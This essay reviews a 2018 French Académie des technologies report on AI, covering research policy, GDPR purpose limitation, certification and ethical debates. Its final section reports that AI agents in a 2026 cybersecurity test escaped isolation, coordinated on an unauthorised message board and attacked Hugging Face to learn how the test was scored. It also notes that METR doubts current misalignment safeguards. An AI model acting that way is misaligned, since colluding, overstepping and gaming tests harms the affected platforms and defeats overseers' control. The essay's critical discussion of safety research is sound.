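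The report criticised European funders for preferring large projects with visible results. In the academy's view, this preference made research expensive without always making it effective, and left research themes without continuity. The report added that spreading money thinly had become so unpopular that research had also lost its diversity.

Yet the academy also wanted to concentrate effort in centres of excellence, public, private and mixed, that could compete with Google and Facebook for researchers. Many of its experts had seen their best students leave for American companies, often for salaries at least ten times higher. The academy recognised that people also left for better data, larger computers and talented colleagues, which a centre could partly provide.

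The experts disagreed about this, according to a footnote on page 79, because large centres tend to concentrate on the same approaches. The academy suggested combining size with diversity, but did not explain how. The disagreement deserved fuller discussion, because neural networks were out of favour for long periods before 2010, and a country that had put all its money into a few fashionable centres could easily have missed them. On the other hand, the cost of training large models has since strengthened the case for sharing computers, if not for sharing research programmes.

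The academy also proposed that researchers spend a few years in companies and engineers a few years in research bodies, extending a practice that Inria had already shown could work. On training, the academy mostly endorsed earlier reports and recommended a British review by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti for its detailed proposals.

The report's most unusual concern was the decline of the French technical press. Small innovative firms had relied on it to become known, and without it, unsure large customers turned to American suppliers. The academy recommended contests, hackathons and other events to make these firms visible. It also wanted the authorities to publicise what AI was already achieving, because French debate focused on AI's distant consequences. Distrust has persisted. In surveys cited by Michallet and Garnier, only 33% of French people trust AI, against 46% worldwide, although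 48% now use generative AI, up from 20% in 2023.

### The Villani report and the national strategy

President Emmanuel Macron announced the national strategy on 29 March 2018, with about €1.5 billion of public money up to 2022. Villani's report had proposed creating a network of AI institutes, giving researchers more computing power, at least doubling starting salaries in public research, and tripling the number of people trained in AI within three years. Much of this resembles the academy's advice, but the academy had voted only two weeks earlier and others had already made similar proposals, so it should not get the credit for these measures.

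The two reports differ most clearly on priorities. Villani wanted to concentrate on health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. Caseau replied in *Artificial Intelligence Applications Ecosystem* that it was hard to guess where France would be strong in five years, and that the state should encourage many combinations of AI with particular industries. This applies the reasoning behind affordable loss to a whole country. The government did not foresee the rise of generative AI and later had to move money to it, which gives his view some support.

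According to the Cour des comptes, the first phase of the strategy, from 2018 to 2022, cost about €1.3 billion, though the state kept poor track of the money. This phase helped create research centres, computing facilities and start-ups. The state did little or nothing about several other priorities, including training and help for the industries that AI would affect most.

The second phase was supposed to spread AI through the economy. The state budgeted €1.1 billion for 2023 to 2025, a third less than it had announced, and had used only 35% of it by the end of June 2025. The court now ranks France third in the world for AI research and training, and counts more than 1,000 AI start-ups. But it found that support for demand from companies had been very modest and that the hoped-for mass adoption had not happened. The strategy worked best where France was already strong, the imbalance Caseau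 had wanted to correct.

The government's Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle gave a more favourable account in February 2025. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025) called France an AI champion and put investment since 2018 at more than €2.5 billion. The court's figures imply that the state had used about €1.7 billion by mid-2025 (€1.3 billion plus 35% of €1.1 billion). The two totals may cover different programmes, and part of the gap could be money that the state had promised but not yet spent.

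Later in 2025 the government addressed demand directly with a plan called *Osez l'IA* ("Dare to use AI"). According to its introduction, companies do not always see what AI could do for them and do not know where to start. The government promised local "ambassadors" to show them. Skills are still a weak point. In a 2026 survey cited by Michallet and Garnier, 20% of small and medium-sized French companies offered their staff training in AI, compared with 57% in Britain. The Cour des comptes was still recommending more movement of staff between public research and companies seven years after the academy had asked for it.

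### How the report was received

Caseau presented the report's argument at a press conference in April 2018, using diagrams of the cycle that links algorithms, services, users and data. In *Artificial Intelligence Applications Ecosystem*, he recalls saying that research deserved some attention but the real battle was over applications, because France was very late in the contest for software platforms.

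The Annales des Mines issue on AI had already introduced the report in March. Caseau's article there covered only the advice to companies, leaving out France's lag and the proposals on research. Its bibliography lists the report as forthcoming, but Serris writes in his introduction to the issue that the academy had published it. Serris coordinated the issue and had been a witness before the commission. The article, the introduction and the press conference are therefore good evidence of how people close to the report wanted others to read it, but not of how outsiders judged it.

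Caseau's blog post also departs from the report on the subject of plans. The academy had asked for an "AI plan" in March, but by the end of April Caseau was recommending Philippe Silberzahn's criticism of the French obsession with plans, along with a review of the Villani report by the consultant Olivier Ezratty. Ezratty had earlier criticised France IA in Opinions Libres' *Les hauts et les bas du plan France Intelligence Artificielle*, where he wrote of the "usual disappointments" of French strategic plans. Caseau warned that his own experience coloured the post, so the change of emphasis may be his and not the academy's.

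## Data protection, certification and the control of AI systems

The Académie des technologies wanted French companies to develop their own AI, which required data. It called large sets of annotated data the starting point of any AI strategy (p. 60). It expected public data sets to cover common problems, but for industrial problems each company would have to collect and label its own data. Alex Lebrun, a chatbot specialist whom Facebook had recruited, thought the next generation of chatbots would come from collecting huge numbers of conversations between customers and support staff.

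The academy also asked the state to open up public data. It adopted the earlier reports' idea of an infrastructure that would make training data available to as many innovative companies as possible, since the American giants already held the personal data of hundreds of millions of users. But customers' conversations are also personal data, and the GDPR was due to apply from May 2018, two months after the academy's vote.

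### The argument over purpose

The academy's case against the GDPR, on pages 60 to 62, has four steps:

1. Machine learning needs large sets of annotated data.
2. Developers grow an algorithm from data, so they can confirm what it is good for only after many rounds of trial.
3. The GDPR requires a company to state its purpose when it collects personal data, and not to reuse the data in incompatible ways. This rule is called purpose limitation.
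4. European companies will therefore struggle to build the data sets that future innovation needs.

The academy called respect for privacy indisputable, but thought European law had a "deterministic and mechanistic" view of computing. Rand Hindi, the head of the start-up Snips, had made a similar complaint in an article, asking whether AI would soon be illegal in Europe. Snips had avoided part of the problem by running its voice assistants on the user's own device.

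The academy proposed judging the purpose for which data is used instead of the purpose for which it was collected. Industry would agree on a standard for processes that use data, and auditors would check that a company followed it. The company could then obtain a *rescrit*, an advance legal ruling. In French tax law, a *rescrit* is a written answer on how the law applies to a situation a taxpayer has described, and it binds the authorities.

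Suppose a bank records its customers' conversations and finds, after a year of experiments, that they reveal early signs of money trouble. Under the academy's scheme, the bank would declare that it planned to use the conversations this way before launching the system, show auditors how it had handled the data, and ask for a ruling. The main legal test would come at this stage, not when the bank made the recordings.

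The academy was less sure of this remedy than its summary suggests. In the summary, on page 6, it wanted the ruling to let companies "escape" the ordinary law of the GDPR. In the fuller discussion, on pages 61 and 62, it also called for a shift to the purpose of use and for audits, but it did not mention a ruling, and it acknowledged that the subject was complex, needed more thought and went beyond the scope of the report. The academy did not explain who would issue the rulings, or what would happen to the data if the answer was no.

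### The case for purpose limitation

Defenders of purpose limitation argue that people can judge a request for their data only if they know what the data are for. Rules that a company may collect only the data it needs, and keep them only as long as it needs them, also mean little without a stated purpose. An audit when the data are used would come too late for someone whose data had already leaked, or who would never have agreed to the collection.

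The GDPR is also more flexible than the academy implied. Article 6(4) allows a company to reuse data for a new purpose that is compatible with the original one. The company has to consider the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. The bank has a good case for using the conversations to improve its answers to customers. Using them to refuse loans is harder to justify, because the link is weaker and the consequences are much worse. The law generally treats scientific research and statistics as compatible purposes if safeguards are in place. It does not cover data unrelated to people, such as the temperature of a machine, so it never threatened many of the industrial projects the academy had in mind.

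The CNIL, the French data protection authority, addresses the academy's main worry in its AI guidance. A developer who cannot list every future use of a general-purpose system may instead describe the type of system and its main foreseeable abilities. "Developing generative AI" is too vague, but describing a language model that answers questions, translates and summarises can be specific enough. The academy was therefore wrong to suggest that the law requires complete control over purposes in advance.

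The report had a better point about uncertainty. A company has to apply the compatibility test itself and risks a large fine if it makes a mistake, which probably deters small firms more than large ones. The GDPR provides for codes of conduct and certification, but neither binds the authorities as a *rescrit* (an advance ruling) would. A *rescrit* could therefore be useful even if purpose limitation stayed as it is.

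The claim of a European handicap is harder to assess. The GDPR also applies to American companies that serve people in Europe, which the academy welcomed as fair. Those companies can still train systems on data from elsewhere. But the academy named no European project that a purpose-limitation rule had stopped, although French data protection law already contained one.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

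In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. One part amends the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, and has been in force since July 2026. The other part would amend the GDPR but is not yet law.

The Commission wanted companies to be able to rely on "legitimate interest" when they train or operate AI with personal data. This legal ground allows processing without consent if the company's interest outweighs the interests of the people affected. Member states opposed the clause in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. It was still missing from the draft of 21 May that Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) describes. On 21 October, member states accepted a version of it in their negotiating position.

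Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, after which negotiations can begin (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). In early October, the camps in Parliament were still far apart (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*).

According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), people would keep the right to object. Sensitive data, such as health records, could be in a training set only by accident. A company that found them would have to delete them or, if it could not, keep them out of the system's answers. The definition of personal data would stay the same, but pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them.

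In noyb's *AI* (2026), the privacy group's founder, Max Schrems, calls the clause a "digital expropriation of Europeans" and argues that it mainly benefits large companies, which have collected the most data. The academy argues nearly the opposite. Both could be partly right, since a looser rule would save a small French company legal costs but would also free far more data for Google or Meta. The group exaggerates when it describes AI processing as automatically lawful, because, as KIberblick points out, companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights. But noyb correctly notes that people already have the right to object, so restating it adds little protection.

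Latvia raised a different problem in comments that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in March. It argued that an exception for a single technology would undermine a law meant to treat all technologies alike. The academy's own thesis supports this objection. The academy insisted that AI is a broad set of methods that blend into ordinary software, and if so, almost any company could claim an exception for AI.

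The October text includes only part of what the academy wanted. It would put training on a firmer legal basis, but in KIberblick's description it does not replace the purpose of collection with the purpose of use or offer an advance ruling.

### Certifying the whole process

The Académie des technologies calls the certification of "intelligent and/or autonomous" processes its most important recommendation (p. 79). Certification would include audits of data handling and cover every stage, from collecting the data through training to use. Each sector would have testing centres with their own data sets, computers and specialists, first in France and then across Europe. The academy had already sent this idea to the French president in June 2017.

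The academy argued for certifying a process and not just a finished product because learning algorithms do not always behave predictably and the data may not represent every situation in which people will use the system. It cited the German car industry as an example but gave no details.

Driving shows why tests of the finished product are not enough. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove their safety on the road. If deaths occur at a rate r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe, n has to be large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

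n = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles,

all without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, and a major software update could make the result obsolete.

A testing centre would therefore also examine how the manufacturer built the system. If the car has to brake for pedestrians, auditors would check whether the recordings include enough darkness, rain and children, and whether annotators marked pedestrians consistently. They would also check that the manufacturer kept its test recordings separate from its training data. Suppose 97% of the test scenes are by day, where the system detects 99.9% of pedestrians, and 3% are by night, where it detects 80%. Its overall score is

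0.97 × 99.9% + 0.03 × 80% ≈ 99.3%,

which looks excellent although the car misses one pedestrian in five at night. The centre could expose this weakness with its own night scenes, limit the certificate to daylight, and require a new audit after retraining.

Certification has limits, because a careful process can still produce a bad system and a manufacturer that knows a centre's tests can train its system to pass them. The centres would therefore have to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly. The academy did not discuss this, who would pay, or whether certification would be compulsory.

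### What exists now

The AI Act has made much of this process compulsory for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before a provider can sell one, the system must undergo a conformity assessment, which covers risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, however, the provider does the assessment itself.

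The amendment of July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, to 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). *AI Act* (European Parliament, 2026) presents the amendment as a way to help companies while keeping the law's main provisions, but the earlier date is almost ten years after the academy's vote.

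Cars come under separate vehicle approval rules, which are the closest to what the academy wanted. For fully automated vehicles, EU rules from 2022 require the authorities to audit the manufacturer's safety management and test the vehicle. The manufacturer must also report on safety once the vehicle is on the road.

Other parts of the proposal exist in several places:

- LNE, the French national testing laboratory, introduced a certificate in 2021 for the processes by which companies design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI.
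- Confiance.ai, a French programme that ran from 2021 to 2024, brought companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales together with researchers to develop methods for trustworthy AI in critical systems. The research institute SystemX led it, and had already recommended work on validating such systems to Villani's mission.
- The EU and its member states have funded testing facilities since 2023 for manufacturing, health, food and farming, and cities.
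- INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation and security, dates from 2025. It coordinates existing bodies, including LNE, Inria and the national cybersecurity agency, and is not a set of centres for particular industries.

The academy therefore anticipated much of what Europe later built. But it intended companies to earn their certificates at its centres, whereas most providers of high-risk systems will be able to sell those systems without going to such a centre.

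### Four ethical debates

The Académie des technologies discusses four ethical debates on pages 81 to 83, in order of how plausible it considers the risks. The first is about fairness, a concern it calls in no way theoretical. A system can inherit bias from its designer's choices and from the way its data was collected. The academy warns that learning from large data sets easily produces "conservative rules" that work for most people at the expense of minorities and the vulnerable. It wants tests, audits and certificates of fairness.

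Certifying fairness is harder than the academy suggested, because reasonable definitions of it conflict. Suppose a lender uses a system to assess 1,000 people in each of two groups. In group A, 500 will fail to repay, and in group B, 200 will. The system flags 500 people in A and 200 in B as bad risks. In both groups, 80% of its flags are correct, and it catches 80% of those who will fail to repay. Yet it wrongly flags 20% of the reliable borrowers in A (100 of 500) and only 5% of those in B (40 of 800). In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, Chouldechova (2017) proved that an imperfect system cannot equalise all these measures when the groups repay at different rates. A testing centre can measure each kind of fairness, but someone else has to decide which one matters most.

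AFCIA, the group that rejects the aim of building AI, asked how society could decide when, if ever, to accept automated decisions, given that technology follows what is possible and business what is profitable. The academy thought the question was justified. It replied that democracies have the tools to decide, provided there is transparency and the authorities organise public debate.

Later law gives the academy some support. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, and member states dropped a proposed change to that article from their first draft on the omnibus, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The AI Act amendment also bans "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. But these measures concern particular uses, whereas AFCIA objected that society had never chosen the aim of AI itself. The academy admitted that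 its answer would not satisfy people who reject that aim, and it proposed no procedure for the public to make that choice.

The academy said little about jobs. It considered the question highly relevant but hard to forecast, and left it for work with economists and sociologists.

The last debate, on control, is about whether a system does what its makers say it does. The academy applied this question to existing systems, such as online recommendations and self-driving cars, and to a future general AI. It called for audits, certification and transparency about intentions, but admitted that this was at the limits of current knowledge.

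The academy proposed a European framework for "responsible AI" to connect these debates. The framework would develop performance and ethical acceptability together, set a common vocabulary, and broaden the goals of AI beyond imitating people. An observatory under a European agency would track how people were using AI (p. 86). The AI Act's public database of high-risk systems partly does this, but it registers products rather than studying AI's use across society.

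### Precaution and superintelligence

AFCIA also raised the precautionary principle, which calls for protective measures against grave dangers even when the science is uncertain. The Académie des technologies replied that only superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, seemed "too great" a risk, and that this risk was "completely theoretical" (p. 83). It added that nobody could separate AI from the rest of computing, that society needed technical progress to meet its other challenges, and that the means of control should develop along with the technology.

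There was a good case for this in 2018. The systems of the time solved narrow problems, and none could make and carry out plans across many fields. Researchers had nothing like a superintelligence to test, so they could not know which precautions would work. Biased decisions were already harming people and deserved attention first. A halt in France would also have done little to slow the United States or China, and would have left France with less experience of controlling AI.

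These are good reasons not to stop research, but they don't justify leaving out the risk. The French constitution's version of the precautionary principle, which covers only the environment, requires authorities to assess uncertain risks and take provisional, proportionate measures. Applied to AI, it could have meant funding safety research and monitoring progress. On pages 72 and 73, the academy advised companies to multiply probability by impact and to plan for distant, unlikely developments with large effects, but it did not apply this advice to society as a whole.

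The academy also overlooked research on how ordinary learning systems can escape their designers' control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had described systems that raise their score in ways their designers do not want, or cause damage as a side effect. Researchers could already study these problems without assuming that superintelligence was near.

By 2026, loss of control over AI agents had occurred in real systems. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test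 was scored. The agents were not superintelligent, and hacking is more likely in a test of hacking skills than in ordinary office work.

In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more reassuring about the present danger. METR's best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July. But METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It found the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A catastrophe caused by superintelligence is still hypothetical, but safety that depends on limited abilities will weaken as models improve. The academy had expected control to develop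 along with the technology, and METR's review suggests that control has fallen behind.
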